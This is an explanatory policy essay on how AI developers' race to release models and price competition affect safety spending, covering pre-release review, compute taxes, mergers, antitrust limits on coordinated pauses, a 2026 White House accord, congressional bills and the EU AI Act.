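Gan lists three ways actual releases differ from this. They come late, which gives the publisher a head start. Laboratories keep some research private, which lets them race on that part. Foreign rivals can read what they publish. An open-weight release may also reveal little about how the developer trained the system. In 2026 such releases probably added to the pressure to hurry, so partial openness may have had the opposite effect from the complete openness in the model.

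### Approval before release

A compulsory review can lower the cost of a company's own tests. If the government takes a month to examine every model, the invented company can run its tests during that month without further delay. The tests then cost it only $20 million, and the smallest accident loss that would justify them falls from $22 billion to $2 billion.

Requiring approval before release does not stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one. A company that expects to win the race this way can wait for permission to sell without losing much time. Reviewers can also come under pressure to hurry, as the safety record of drugs approved near the US drug regulator's deadlines suggests.

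The US government has asked for early access to models but hasn't made approval compulsory. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the president's June order asks for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. If a release had to wait for the whole period, the shorter version would save the invented company about $400 million. Outsiders can't judge how demanding the reviews are. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), an advocacy group and its allies urge the administration to publish its framework, arguing that the public must be able to oversee how the government reviews frontier models.

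### Dearer computing power

Governments could try to slow the race by taxing chips, but this might make AI less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy computing and divide it between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds that the company avoids a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the computing it buys for each purpose. A and B are constants, α and β measure how fast safety and performance, respectively, grow with computing, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When computing becomes more expensive, companies buy less for both purposes. If the companies are identical, safety then improves only if θ is greater than α/β, which means that the risk added by higher performance had been outweighing the benefit of computing spent on safety.

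Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster are 4 to 1, and a tax leads companies to halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1. If θ is 0.5, they worsen to about 3.4 to 1. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so the direction of the effect is unknown. Jensen and colleagues got their results by solving the model for many sets of values, not by a general proof.

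A tax on computing would not protect monitoring from price competition. It would raise the cost of running a filter as well as the cost of running the model, so a seller without a filter would still have lower costs.

The effect of subsidies is just as uncertain. A large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to be careful. A modest subsidy may increase the danger, because a rival that falls slightly behind has reason to cut corners. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, concludes that price changes alone don't look especially promising and that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

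### Mergers and more resources

A merger between leading developers could relieve both pressures, because the merged company would have fewer rivals to race against and could more easily charge for its filters. In Gan's scenario, reducing the number of racing laboratories from three to two lowers the probability of catastrophe about as much as the 25 per cent safety share does.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help. But restricting companies' access to chips can raise the risk in a market below the critical size, where companies would spend part of any extra resources on safety. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the paper's model, a public project that puts safety before speed also helps, because private companies respond by being more cautious.

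The objection to mergers is that customers would pay more and a few companies would hold more power. A merged company would also have no new reason to prevent harm to outsiders, even if it could better afford to.

### What competition law allows

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) considers a pact in which laboratories promise not to undercut one another's prices so that each can afford its safety research. US courts could treat the pact as price fixing, which is illegal per se, so they would not weigh its benefits. A legal minimum standard for monitoring would protect the same spending without an agreement between companies.

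Agreements about pace are also risky. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a coordinated pause, an idea from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities.

| How the pause comes about | Legal position, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk that a court finds an illegal limit on output |
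| Each company promises a shared auditor to pause when any model fails | Risky, though a court might weigh the benefits |
| A law requires the pause | No violation |

US courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy, so companies can legally watch each other and slow down as long as they don't agree to do so. The unspoken pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model would probably be legal. The separate delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 would probably be legal too, unless the companies had arranged them together.

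Most joint safety work, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but Felstead argues that legal uncertainty still discourages it. In December 2024 the two federal competition agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. An existing law on joint research protects many such projects from being judged illegal per se, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. Under any exception, companies could use safety as a pretext for keeping a profitable product scarce.

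### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), but there is no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for the controls and reviews by the companies' boards follow in January. The companies therefore have to hire auditors before they have agreed what the auditors should check.

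The Accord mainly addresses the pressure on monitoring. It imposes similar costs on six large companies at the same time, and an auditor might notice a cut in monitoring that customers would miss. But the Accord doesn't cover specialist hosts or Chinese developers, which include some of the cheapest sellers. The companies also hire their own auditors, just as drivers choose their own emissions inspectors, and they don't have to publish the results.

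The Accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. If audits made safety research more productive, the laboratories in the model would offset 26 to 34 per cent of the gain by going faster. Gan also notes that the signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which may raise questions under competition law.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, none of which had become law by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

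Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. It addresses the capability race more than the cost of monitoring, although a regulator could make good filters a condition of approval. Its main weakness may be the regulator's capacity. At the pace of releases in autumn 2026, a regulator that took a month to review each model would have had several to review at once.

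Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model could restrain the capability race in extreme cases, but a careful seller would still compete with rivals that spend less on monitoring.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, addresses both pressures. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see whether monitoring had weakened. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow. The main objection is that most of the provisions would start only after 18 months, by which time the invented company would have released six more models.

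Any of these bills would normally need the president's signature. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red-teaming, to reduce serious risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies a year later.

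The EU AI Act's duties partly relieve both price competition and the capability race. Every developer that sells a covered model in Europe has to pay for evaluation, so none can undercut the others by skipping it. The accompanying code of practice, which sets aside four weeks for most evaluations, also makes it harder to gain time by testing less. But the Act doesn't set a common pace, so a company that finishes training first can still release first.

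The fines may be too small to matter in a race. The maximum is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's maximum would be about $138 million in 2026, less than the hypothetical company loses by waiting a month. Because the maximum rises with turnover, it would exceed $1 billion in 2027.

The Act also does little about price competition among hosts. Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model, so a business that only hosts another company's open weights can generally still compete on price by leaving out the filter.
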